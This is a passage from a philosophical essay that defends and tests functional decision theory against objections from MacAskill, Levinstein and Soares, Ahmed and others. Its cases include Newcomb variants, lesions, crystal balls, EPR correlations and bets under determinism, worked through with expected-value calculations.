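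MacAskill thinks that cases where the predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm, or anything like it, seriously undermine FDT. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or by how the agent has acted before. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that he will struggle to leave the box behind. MacAskill holds that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. FDT's defenders could accept this verdict, but he replies that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on the predictor's method.

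Nationality is a poor example for MacAskill's argument. An English agent who knows the rule knows that B is empty, so they get $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only B. The usual case for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich, which isn't true among the English. So the predictor's method does seem to matter to the intuition, at least when the agent knows the method and can see the cue. A hidden gene suits the argument better, because one-boxers do end up rich in that case. But it also closely resembles the smoking lesion, where most people think managing the evidence is a mistake.

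His other two examples may not lead FDT to two-box. Suppose the predictor fills B if Fiona one-boxed the last ten times she faced Newcomb's problem. If nothing that matters to her decision has changed since, the same function produced all ten choices from effectively the same input. When she supposes that it returns "two-box", she supposes that it did so then too, just as she treats her weekly decisions about the gym as one decision. The record of her choices therefore depends on her function, and she takes one box. If the record shows only how promptly she returns library books, it contains the function's outputs for other inputs, and she has much less reason to think it would be different if she two-boxed.

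The green paint case is harder to classify. The predictor relies on knowing how the agent responds to green things. That response is part of his input-output map if the colour affects his deliberation, and a reflex if he reaches for the box without deliberating. The predictor also helped bring about the act she predicted, which makes her partly an interfering predictor.

MacAskill allows that a prediction might depend on the agent's decision even if the predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm. But he says nobody can assess such claims without an account of the conditionals involved, and until one exists FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note". This is the stronger part of his objection. I sorted his examples by judgment, and another defender of FDT might sort the green box differently.

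Realistic cases also differ from these examples in that nobody tells the agent how the predictor works, so she has to average over graphs, as she did when she was unsure whether her predictor read a gene. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains (2*a* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 if the prediction depends on her function, where *a* is the predictor's accuracy in that case, and loses $1,000 if it doesn't.

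| Accuracy if the prediction depends on her function | One-boxing is better if the chance that it does exceeds |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 980 |
| 60% | 1 in 200 |
| 51% | 1 in 20 |

With these payoffs, FDT recommends two-boxing only to an agent who is fairly sure that the cue has nothing to do with her function. That is a much smaller group of cases than those in which the predictor isn't running a simulation.

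### Does the advice jump?

MacAskill's second objection is that FDT draws a sharp distinction between cases that don't differ sharply. He imagines a physical process S, such as a lesion, which tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in box B. FDT then recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that S works through another agent, who sees that S will make someone one-box and so puts money in that person's box B. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will now recommend one-boxing, because the agent is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that adding an agent should matter so much.

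It would be arbitrary if the right choice depended on whether the predictor is an agent, but FDT doesn't imply that it does. The predictor who reads eye colour is an agent, and Levinstein and Soares still two-box. The choice depends on how the second agent gets from S to her forecast. If she follows a rule such as "fill the box whenever S is present", she only passes on the effect of S, and a machine could replace her. If she uses S and everything else she knows to work out what this person will conclude, her forecast depends on that conclusion. A machine that did the same work would predict just as well without being an agent, just as a calculator does arithmetic without being one.

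MacAskill also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on this presumption. In a series of cases, S gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor. FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one somewhere in the series, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny change in the physical make-up of S could change what a person ought to do.

The defender who proposed pragmatic FDT in July 2026 answered that there can be several switches, each at the point where a dependence the agent can use appears or disappears. He considers four predictors. The first goes by nationality, and the agent two-boxes. The second is a perceptive person with a good instinct for who will one-box. The defender says the agent should usually two-box here too, and will be predicted to. The third is a true simulator, so she one-boxes. The fourth runs a simulation that the agent can distinguish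 from reality, so she one-boxes in the simulation and two-boxes in reality.

He adds that if Scots one-box because they follow something like FDT, and the predictor still reads only their nationality, they are making a mistake. Once they notice, they will take both boxes and find B full. The correlation would then disappear, so a nationality predictor can't stay accurate about people who follow FDT and know her method. An English person might try to profit by faking a Scottish accent, but this works only if the predictor uses accent as her cue. Carl would also fake the accent if he could do so before the prediction, since it would cause the predictor to fill his box.

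We can test the reply by assigning numbers to the series. Let *d* be the difference that Fiona's output makes to the chance that B is full. One-boxing is better than two-boxing by *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Suppose that with probability *s* the predictor consults a model of Fiona's reasoning that is right 99% of the time, and otherwise goes by nationality. Then *d* is 0.98 × *s*.

| Chance *s* that the predictor consults the model | Gain from one-boxing |
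|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | −$20 |
| 1/980 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $8,800 |
| 0.1 | $97,000 |
| 1 | $979,000 |

The advice switches at 1/980, but near that point the wrong choice costs Fiona a few dollars at most. Any theory that maximises expected value has thresholds like this. In the standard problem, for example, EDT's advice changes as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

The same arithmetic counts against the July 2026 verdict on the perceptive person. Suppose her instinct is right only 60% of the time, but because people's faces and manner reflect what they are going to do, as the hitchhiker's flush did. Then *d* is 0.2, and one-boxing is better by $199,000. Two-boxing is correct only if her impression would hardly change with the agent's decision, for instance because she responds to a generally honest face. In the last case in his series, the predictor's simulation one-boxes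 while the real agent takes both boxes. The predictor has got the agent wrong, so this is no longer a case with an accurate predictor.

In the table, dependence comes in degrees, but the official definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't allow for this, because two systems either compute the same function or they don't. An agent who is unsure whether S computes her function can still grow more confident in small steps, and her expected gain will rise smoothly. But MacAskill can ask about an agent who knows every physical fact. For her, *d* might go from 0 to 0.98 between one version of S and the next.

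This is often no objection. Cutting one wire in a calculator can change every answer it gives, and a small change to S that makes it respond to her reasoning for the first time makes a large difference to her. The objection is stronger if neighbouring versions of S behave alike and differ only inside, like the sorting table that an engineer computed and the one that someone filled in correctly by throwing dice. FDT needs to treat those two tables differently, but if there were a long series of tables between them, each partly computed and partly filled in by dice, it isn't clear where in the series FDT's treatment would change.

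### A lesion that changes who decides

A gene or a lesion can also work by altering the decision procedure itself. It does so in James Joyce's Murder Lesion, which Levinstein and Soares discuss as an alleged counterexample to FDT. An agent is pointing a gun at a despot, Alfred, and cares only about how life in her country will go. If she shoots and hits, life there improves by 10. If she shoots and misses, he takes revenge, and it gets worse by 30. Not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit.

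Carl's judgment about whether to shoot changes as he becomes surer of what he will do. Based on the population, he has a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so if he becomes sure that he will shoot, the value of shooting falls to about −16.7. On Joyce's version of CDT, he goes back and forth until he gives himself a 25% chance of having the lesion, at which point both acts are worth 0. Levinstein and Soares object that he will then sometimes shoot even if nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, which gets him −7.5 on average when he could have had 0. They put his chance of shooting at 25% however strong the correlation is. That figure is right when the correlation is nearly perfect, but with the original figures his chance of shooting is about 32%.

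It might seem that Fiona should reason as Carl does, with her function's output in place of his act. Levinstein and Soares reject this because a lesion can't change what a function returns. The lesion must instead affect which procedure controls her body. In the version they work out, everyone has one of two built-in programs:

- The first shoots automatically with probability *y*, and otherwise does what FDT says.
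- The second refrains automatically with probability *y*, and otherwise does what FDT says.

A person with the lesion has the first program with probability *x* and the second otherwise. For a person without it, the probabilities are reversed. FDT's verdict makes a difference only when neither program acts automatically, which has probability 1 − *y* for everyone. The gain from outputting "shoot" is therefore

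(1 − *y*) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2*y*

This is positive unless *y* is 1, so Fiona shoots. On this account, the lesion is an outside cause that influences whether she carries out her plan but isn't part of it, and it is irrelevant to her that most people who shoot have the lesion.

The result assumes that FDT is in control equally often with and without the lesion. If the chance that it is in control is *c* in someone with the lesion and *n* in someone without it, the gain from shooting becomes 8*n* − 6*c*. If *c* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.1, the gain is −2.2, and Fiona should not shoot. In that case, if her deliberation has any effect, that is a sign that her hands will shake. This supports Levinstein and Soares's claim that there are many other ways to fill in the story and that different ones may have different correct answers.

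Their version also doesn't fit the story's statistics if the whole population follows FDT. Setting *x* to 8/9 and *y* to 0.9 gives the correct 80% and 10%, but only if the procedure's advice is against shooting. FDT's advice is to shoot, which raises the figures to 90% and 20%, and no other values of *x* and *y* would bring them back to 80% and 10%. So Fiona must be unlike the people the statistics came from, which is close to the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares made about the smoking lesion.

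Now suppose the lesion changes deliberation itself, perhaps by making people give too little weight to the risk of a miss. People with and without it then compute different functions. If she can tell from her own reasoning which function she computes, she knows whether she will miss, and the decision is easy. If she can't, she is like the smoker who doesn't know her own preferences, and she treats the lesion as an outside cause for the same reason.

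Not every inborn condition is an outside cause, however. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares think the most natural reading is that being a psychopath is a matter of what one would do in various circumstances, and one's decision algorithm determines that. Fiona therefore supposes that if she pressed the button she would be a psychopath, so she doesn't press it, even though she accepts that people are born psychopaths or not and that pressing it wouldn't cause her to be one.

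They also mention the other reading, on which psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls her acts directly, as in their version of Murder Lesion. Psychopaths could behave the same way on both readings. The readings differ on whether the condition consists of the outputs of a person's decision function or is something else that influences her acts. A gene is a molecule, so it belongs to the second kind, however well it predicts what people do. Character traits such as courage or honesty are harder to classify, because people use those words both for how someone would choose and for whatever makes her choose that way.

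### Rewarding the way a choice is reached

A predictor might also read the decision procedure and respond to more than its output. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in most situations, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. Causal decision theorists, including Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, can say that Newcomb's problem is similarly rigged in favour of EDT and FDT.

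Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to *what* the agent will decide, whereas the alphabet predictor responds to *how* she decides. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem that pays people for following EDT, or for being disposed to two-box in some other problem, is therefore unfair. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, and say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse. Yudkowsky had also limited his claim for FDT's forerunner, timeless decision theory, saying that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent in "a large class of problems".

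The restriction is reasonable, since no theory could do best against a predictor who punishes people for holding that theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet state the restriction precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what each person does, so the problem technically meets the definition of fair. Yet Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

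The phrase "in that problem" also causes trouble if the agent chooses a whole policy, because the policy includes her behaviour in other problems. Suppose a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and an agent expects to meet either the mind reader or Newcomb's predictor. Two-boxing costs her $979,000 with the predictor and gains her $1,000,000 with the mind reader. If she has to choose her policy before she knows which she will meet, she should two-box whenever the mind reader's probability is above about 49.5%. For an agent choosing a policy, this is an ordinary trade-off, although the payment looks unfair if we consider only the meeting with the mind reader.

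If a plan is a function, it is reasonably easy to tell fair problems from unfair ones. Two agents with the same input-output table should get the same result, and a predictor who treats them differently is responding to something other than their plans. But FDT's defenders also have reason to care about the steps a procedure takes, because two systems can produce the same outputs by luck. If the plan is the program, the alphabet predictor reads the agent's plan just as Newcomb's predictor does, so defenders can no longer say that she rewards something other than the plan.

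Defenders of FDT can still appeal to what deliberation controls. Fiona chooses her output by deliberating, but she doesn't choose which program does the deliberating. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore distinguish having no say in one's decision procedure from having no say in one's acts. A causal decision theorist may answer that a fixed procedure has a fixed output, so an agent has no more say in her acts than in her procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares object that, by the same reasoning, a deterministic agent who follows CDT would have no say in what she does.

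Suppose Fiona meets the alphabet predictor and concludes that she should pick the act that comes first alphabetically. A predictor who reads her whole program will punish her because she used FDT to reach that conclusion, while one who looks only at the rule she finally applied will reward her. The second predictor is responding to a fact about her method rather than her act, but her deliberation still settles that fact.

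CliqueBot is unfair by this standard because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that cooperates. FairBot seems fair, since it looks for a proof of what its opponent will do, but if the length of proofs is limited, it may cooperate with one program and defect against another that computes the same function in steps that are harder to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how or why someone one-boxes doesn't matter to Newcomb's predictor, "so long as you one-box predictably". But a person's predictability depends on how she reasons as well as on what she concludes. Two people might both be certain to one-box, one after simple reasoning and the other after a long, tangled argument. If the predictor can follow only the simple reasoning, the first person will find $1,000,000 in box B, but the second may find it empty.

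## Which cases are not settled by the structure of the agent's mind?

We can sort cases by whether the agent's program and its inputs fix her act, and whether they also fix the fact that correlates with it. In the standard Newcomb's problem, they fix the act and come close to fixing the contents of box B. Cases that involve chance, foreknowledge, quantum physics or determinism don't fit this pattern. For example, if an agent decides by tossing a coin, a predictor who can follow all her reasoning may still not know what she will do. A crystal ball may also show someone exactly what an agent will do even if he knows nothing about how she thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss hardly any of these cases, so we mostly have to infer Fiona's choices from their equation and their definition of subjunctive dependence.

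### A coin that the predictor can't foresee

Suppose Fiona decides by flipping a physical coin, possibly biased, so that she takes only box B with probability *p*. The predictor has read Fiona's program and knows *p*, but can't foresee how the coin will land. What Fiona should do depends on how the predictor uses *p*.

The predictor might toss a similar coin of her own and fill B with probability *p*. Fiona then gets the million with probability *p*, and the extra $1,000 whenever her own coin makes her take both boxes:

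*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

At one half, this comes to $500,500. The total rises with *p*, so Fiona does best to take one box without using the coin. But the predictor might instead fill B whenever *p* is above one half. If *p* is 0.51, Fiona is then certain to get the million and also gets the $1,000 in 49% of cases, for an average of $1,000,490.

| Chance *p* of taking only B | Predictor fills B with probability *p* | Predictor fills B if *p* is above one half |
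|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $500 |
| 0.51 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.9 | $900,100 | $1,000,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under the second rule, no value of *p* is best. Fiona gets more with 0.501 than with 0.51, and more again with 0.5001, but box B is empty at exactly 0.5. The FDT equation selects the option with the highest expected value, and there isn't one. This is a fault in the problem rather than in FDT, since EDT has no best option here either. Nozick avoided it in his original version by stipulating that the predictor leaves B empty if she expects the agent to randomise.

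We can account for the coin without a new kind of dependence by treating the way it lands as an input, so that Fiona's policy is "one box on heads, two on tails". Her program and this input together fix her act, while the program alone fixes what the predictor does. Suppose the predictor uses the second rule and Fiona's coin, which has a 51% chance of heads, lands heads. She can be sure that B is full, and she could take the $1,000 as well. But if her policy had been to take both boxes on heads too, *p* would have been 0 and B would have been empty, so she leaves the $1,000. Carl, who follows CDT, takes both boxes however the coin lands. The predictor foresees this and leaves B empty, so Carl gets only $1,000.

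A cosmic ray can also separate the act from the program, as when it makes Fiona's body take both boxes after her program has returned "one-box". If a ray reverses Fiona's act with probability *r*, and the predictor reads her program perfectly but can't foresee the ray, her two possible outputs are worth:

- "One-box": $1,000,000 + *r* × $1,000
- "Two-box": $1,000 − *r* × $1,000

With *r* at 0.01, Fiona's expected payoff is $1,000,010 if her program returns "one-box" and $990 if it returns "two-box". The ray gives her no reason to decide on two boxes, because she profits from it only if her program returns "one-box". FDT gives a verdict here without CDT, since the ray is just another cause of her act.

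### Seeing the act itself

Suppose the predictor's model is replaced with a crystal ball that shows what Fiona's body will do tomorrow. The ball's owner fills box B if he sees her take one box, and he doesn't need to know anything about her mind. If Fiona lets a coin decide, the ball shows what she does after the coin has landed. She gets $1,000,000 with probability *p* and $1,000 otherwise, which is the same average as when the predictor tosses a coin of her own. The ball also shows the effect of any cosmic ray. If the probability *r* that a ray reverses her act is 0.01, deciding on one box is worth $990,010 and deciding on two is worth $10,990. If *r* were above 0.5, she should decide on two boxes so that she would probably end up taking one.

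These figures assume that what the ball shows changes when Fiona's output does. That depends on why the ball is always right. If light from tomorrow travels back to it, her act causes the picture and the picture causes the million, so even Carl should take one box. But *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) points out that in a Newcomb problem the contents of the box must be causally independent of the choice. (The prediction needn't come first.) If we stipulate that the ball matches her act without any causal connection, EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends two.

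FDT's official definition doesn't support one-boxing in this version. The ball doesn't compute Fiona's function, or anything else, so on a strict reading it matches her act only in the way the pink calculators match each other, and she should do as Carl does. Levinstein and Soares suggest otherwise when they say that Death's decision depends on the agent's algorithm as long as his predictions are reliable, however he makes them. To follow them, Fiona needs a wider notion of dependence, on which a fact depends on her output if it would match whatever act the output led to. This would include the ball and exclude a gene, which stays the same whatever she does. But the stipulation has removed the only ordinary reason to think that the ball would have shown something else if she had acted differently, so applying the wider notion to the ball means assuming what the notion was supposed to explain.

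Two philosophers have argued that such cases favour acting as EDT recommends. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, Huw Price thinks that supernatural foreknowledge reveals a deep problem for CDT and that we should replace it with what he calls "EviCausalism". Nikk Effingham makes the narrower claim that information from time travellers leads CDT and EDT to the same act, so a causal decision theorist can make the evidential theorist's choice for causal reasons. Both rely on the idea that what depends causally on an act is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen.

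In Effingham's main example, his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past, so war looks likely. But a friend could trick the present Effingham into believing that a war has happened, poison him with polonium and send him back in time. The dying visitor would then be the deceived Effingham, and everyone else could live. Effingham thinks the friend should do this.

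If the friend follows the policy version of FDT, he probably shouldn't stage the deception. The case resembles the letter about termites, where paying brings more letters but doesn't get rid of any termites. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which the friend would stage the deception if a visitor appeared, and 1,000 in which he would not. Wars don't depend on his disposition, so suppose ten worlds in each group have one. In the second group, a visitor can come only from a real war, so every visit is followed by one. In the first group, visitors can also come from staged wars, and most visits may be followed by peace. The first group still has ten wars, and people there have also been poisoned for nothing.

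Effingham could reject the supposition that both groups have the same number of wars. Only consistent histories can happen, and nobody knows how likely one with a staged war is compared with one with a real war. If a willingness to stage wars made real ones rarer, Fiona would have a reason to be willing. The disagreement is also about what to hold fixed. Effingham's friend takes the visit as given and asks what would best explain it, whereas an agent choosing a policy compares histories with and without the visit.

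Bourne and Caddick Bourne doubt that either foreknowledge or time travel can settle what is rational. In any Newcomb problem, they argue, each side has reasons only by its own standards. A one-boxer can ask a two-boxer why she isn't rich, and the two-boxer can ask why the one-boxer isn't *richer*, since he could have taken another $1,000. They think missing out like this makes a choice look absurd or ironic, which is a real but aesthetic drawback and doesn't make the choice irrational. A causal decision theorist can therefore keep taking both boxes in front of a crystal ball. This reply is fair to Carl, but it doesn't help Fiona. She isn't sure whether the ball depends on her output, and learning that either choice would look absurd doesn't tell her.

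### A bet on entangled particles

Quantum physics supplies correlations that are just as strange as a crystal ball's, and physicists have measured them. The best known come from a thought experiment by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (EPR). A source sends two "entangled" particles to two devices that are far apart. Each device has a switch with three settings, and it displays "yes" or "no". Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, list the facts that matter for betting:

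- If the switches are on the same setting, the devices always display the same answer.
- If the switches are on different settings, the answers match 25% of the time.
- Each device on its own displays "yes" half the time, whatever its setting.

*Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton 2014) uses these facts to argue against CDT. In one of its bets, as Koberinski and colleagues describe it, both switches are on the same setting, and the agent in effect pays *z* dollars, where *z* is between 0 and 1, for a ticket that pays $1 if the answers match and nothing if they differ. The answers always match, so she is sure to gain at any price below $1. But suppose she thinks that nothing causes the answers to match, and for that reason gives a match a probability of only 0.9. At a price of $0.95 she expects to lose $0.05, so she turns down a sure gain of $0.05.

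Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* discusses a second bet, from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent first chooses two different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3). She then bets either that the answers will be the same, which pays $2, or that they will differ, which pays $1. At the measured frequencies, "same" is worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and "different" is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75.

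Ahmed argues that CDT endorses a bet on "same". He thinks a causal decision theorist should treat each answer as independent of the other device's setting and answer, because the devices are causally isolated. We can reconstruct the rest as follows:

1. The devices always agree on matching settings. If each answer depends only on its own device's setting, both devices must be following the same table, such as "yes on 1, yes on 2, no on 3".
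2. The table has three entries but only two possible answers, so at least two entries are the same.
3. The chances of a match for the three pairs of settings therefore add up to at least 1, even if the agent doesn't know which table the devices are following.
4. Let *m* be the largest of these chances. Betting on "same" with that pair is worth $2 × *m*.
5. The best bet on "different" is worth $1 minus the smallest chance. By step 3, this is no more than the other two chances added together, and so no more than $2 × *m*.

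The agent will therefore think "same" is at least as good as "different". But the measured chances add up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which step 3 rules out. John Bell proved in 1964 that no local account of this kind can reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists have no reason to accept assumptions that Bell refuted. If the relevant chances are those of quantum physics, CDT recommends "different", as EDT does. He adds that once a run with both switches on the same setting is over, the displayed answers match, so it is hard to see in what sense the chance of a match could still be one half. Koberinski and colleagues agree that CDT should take account of every lawlike correlation, causal or not. They also find a contradiction in Ahmed and Caulton's argument against CDT. On one of its hypotheses, the two answers depend on each other without a cause,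 yet the argument requires causal decision theorists to treat them as independent.

Ahmed and Caulton anticipate part of this. They say the chances relevant to CDT should represent how strongly an act tends to bring about an outcome on a single occasion, and that these chances may differ from long-run frequencies, as in Newcomb's problem. They also limit their claim to three of eight possible explanations of the experiment, and concede that the conflict doesn't arise on any many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In a note on earlier work, they reject a similar argument in Cavalcanti's *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) because it treats the choices of two experimenters as if one agent made both. On balance the replies seem right. A causal decision theorist who knows the measured frequencies can use them without claiming that one device influences the other.

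Like the two calculators, the two devices agree without exchanging signals, but they aren't both computing one function of their settings. If they were, they would be following a shared table, and their answers would match at least a third of the time on average across the three pairs of different settings. They match only a quarter of the time. The correlation between the devices therefore isn't subjunctive dependence in the official sense or ordinary causal dependence, and the definition of FDT doesn't cover it. Fiona can still bet on "different" if her graph has a single variable for the pair of answers, with chances that depend on both settings. Her verdict would then come from physics, as Carl's can.

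On one of Ahmed and Caulton's three hypotheses, the particles do carry a table, but the table correlates with the settings the agent is going to choose, although neither causes the other. If so, the bet is a Newcomb-type case. The particles contain no model of Fiona, so on a strict reading she holds the probabilities of the tables fixed while she varies her choice. By the steps above, she expects at least as much from "same" as from "different", although "same" earns $0.25 less per round. To avoid this loss, she needs a wider notion of dependence that includes any lawlike link with her choice. Koberinski and colleagues would say she needn't worry, because they think the kind of theory Ahmed and Caulton use here can't reproduce entanglement.

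### Betting on the past

If determinism is true, every choice correlates perfectly with the distant past, because the state of the world at any earlier time and the laws of nature together determine what happens later. Ahmed uses this correlation to construct a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy tells Suzie that a slip of paper in his pocket has a proposition P written on it. She can raise her hand to bet on P at long odds, or lower it to bet on P at short odds.

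| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. She is sure that determinism is true. She wins $1 if she lowers her hand, since P is then true, and loses $1 if she raises it, since P is then false. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2, which EDT also recommends.

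CDT recommends Bet 1. Suzie can't affect the distant past, so she gives P the same probability, *q*, whichever hand movement she considers. Bet 1 is then worth $11 × *q* − $1 and Bet 2 is worth $11 × *q* − $10, so Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever *q* is. This reasoning relies on David Lewis's account, the standard one, of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. We imagine a world exactly like ours until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle", such as the firing of one extra neuron, produces the other act. The distant past is the same in that world, so P keeps its truth value. Bet 1 wins $10 only in a world where such a miracle has happened, and Suzie is certain that she doesn't live in one.

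Some causal decision theorists, including Sobel and Joyce, answer that Suzie has no genuine decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that people can still need advice in such cases. In one of their examples, the past determines which of two acts the agent performs, but the agent performs the same act under two of the hypotheses about the past. That act loses $100 if the first is true and wins $200 if the second is. They think someone who is practically certain of the first should avoid the act, while someone who is practically certain of the second should perform it. An adviser who told both of them "do what you will" would ignore this difference.

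Sandgren and Williamson propose Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent strikes out every outcome that she is certain would break the laws of nature, adjusts her probabilities to what remains, and then calculates as CDT does. Suzie strikes out winning $10 and losing $10, which leaves Bet 1 losing $1 and Bet 2 winning $1, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem the agent strikes out nothing, because a mistaken prediction doesn't break any law she knows of, so she still takes both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory can secure two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. The crystal ball case suggests why, since Sandgren and Williamson allow that one might also strike out outcomes that contradict an oracle or a time traveller. If Carl strikes out the outcomes in which an infallible ball is wrong, only $1,000,000 for one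 box and $1,000 for two remain, so he takes one box.

Sandgren and Williamson are also unsure how certain the agent has to be. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that she will lower her hand if P is true and raise it if P is false. If she may strike out only what she is certain would break a law, she strikes out nothing and takes Bet 1. Yet people in her position who take Bet 1 lose $0.89 on average, while those who take Bet 2 win $0.89. MacAskill's complaint about sudden jumps seems stronger here than it was against FDT, because these choices are $1.78 apart, whereas Fiona's were worth almost the same when her advice switched from two boxes to one.

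Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* starts from a different principle, that an agent should hold fixed every fact her decision doesn't causally affect. For Suzie, these facts include the laws and the fact that the laws connect the falsity of P with raising her hand. Lewis's small miracle violates the second fact. Kment concludes that an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that such facts determine her act, follow CDT on the assumption that they don't, and average the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. Suzie is certain of determinism, so she follows EDT and takes Bet 2.

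Kment accepts that his theory departs from CDT in some Newcomb problems, and a simple calculation suggests how far. Let *d* be the agent's probability that facts outside her influence determine her act, and suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not they do. If the weights are her probabilities, she should take one box whenever *d* is above 1 in 980. Fiona had the same threshold when she was unsure whether the predictor modelled her, but here the threshold doesn't depend on the agent's mind or on any model of it. By the same reasoning, a determinist who didn't know whether she had the smoking lesion would have to give up smoking, whereas Fiona would smoke.

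### Does the past depend on the decision function?

These replies are repairs to CDT. To find out what Fiona would do in Suzie's place, we have to ask whether P depends on the output of her decision function. Nothing on Earth in 10 million BC was computing that function. If she concludes from this alone that the state of the world then was independent of her output, she takes Bet 1 and loses $1, as Carl does.

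But P is also a claim about what the state of the world on that day leads to. Suppose a clerk set a calculator yesterday to add 6288 and 1048 this afternoon. Yesterday's arrangements ensure a display of 7336, but if the sum had been different, the same arrangements would have ensured a different display. Likewise, if Fiona's function had returned "raise", the same ancient state and the same laws would have led to a raised hand, and P would have been false. So P depends on her output even though the ancient state doesn't. She compares winning $1 with losing $1 and takes Bet 2.

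This reading of FDT goes slightly beyond the official definition. The definition relates the behaviour of one physical system to that of another, while P is a claim about what a physical state determines. The reading also conflicts with Ahmed's remark that the truth of P in any possible world depends only on how that world was on the day in question, but his remark is about possible worlds, and Fiona is supposing something impossible.

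Her verdict also depends on the wording of the slip. Suppose it states only that a certain electron was in state S on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, with no mention of what S leads to, and that Fiona somehow knows this is true exactly when she is going to lower her hand. If Billy chose S by working forward from possible past states to what Fiona would do, his calculation included her deliberation. He would have written a different state if her function had returned something else, so the bet still depends on her output and she takes Bet 2. If the sentence matches her act by sheer luck, like the sorting table filled in by throwing dice, strict FDT treats the electron as independent, so she takes Bet 1 and loses $1. Suzie would face the same payoffs in both cases, and EDT would recommend Bet 2 each time.

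The laws of nature raise a similar question. In Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, an agent chooses between endorsing and denying a deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, that the evidence favours. In Kment's version of the bet, she gets 1 for asserting a truth and 0 for asserting a falsehood. Suppose she is 90% confident that the theory is true. Intuitively, she should endorse it. But on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if the theory is true, a law would have been broken had she acted differently, and the theory would then have been false. Kment shows that CDT therefore never ranks endorsing the theory above denying it, however confident she is. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, call this a bias against deterministic laws and blame the account of counterfactuals rather than CDT itself.

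Fiona avoids the bias because she can suppose that her function returns "deny" instead of "endorse" without supposing that any neuron broke a law. She holds the laws fixed, so endorsing the theory is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1. The laws don't depend on her output in either scenario, and in this one holding them fixed gives her the right answer.

McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, a different choice in a deterministic world would mean that either the laws had been violated or the distant past had been different. Fiona instead keeps both the past and the laws and changes what follows from them, which requires her to suppose something mathematically false. As before, she then has to decide which steps of her deliberation come out differently. If only the last step changes, she can leave the rest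 of her model alone. If the change is in some general fact about how cells respond to one another, other people's brains would have worked differently too, and it is no longer clear that Billy would have offered her the bet.

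## Should an act be judged by the plan it belongs to?

Suppose Fiona knows what her plan is and which facts depend on it. She sees that both transparent boxes are full and leaves the $1,000 behind, because a policy of doing so is worth about $979,000 more than always taking both. Carl, who follows CDT, can accept this figure but denies that it gives her a reason to leave the $1,000 now, when she can see the million and gains nothing by taking less. They disagree about whether a good plan makes the acts that belong to it rational.

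### Gauthier's inference

Gauthier, who devised the constrained maximizer, held that it is rational to act on a rational disposition. He called a disposition rational if the agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) restates the principle in terms of plans. If following a plan that includes an act maximised expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should perform the act when its time comes.

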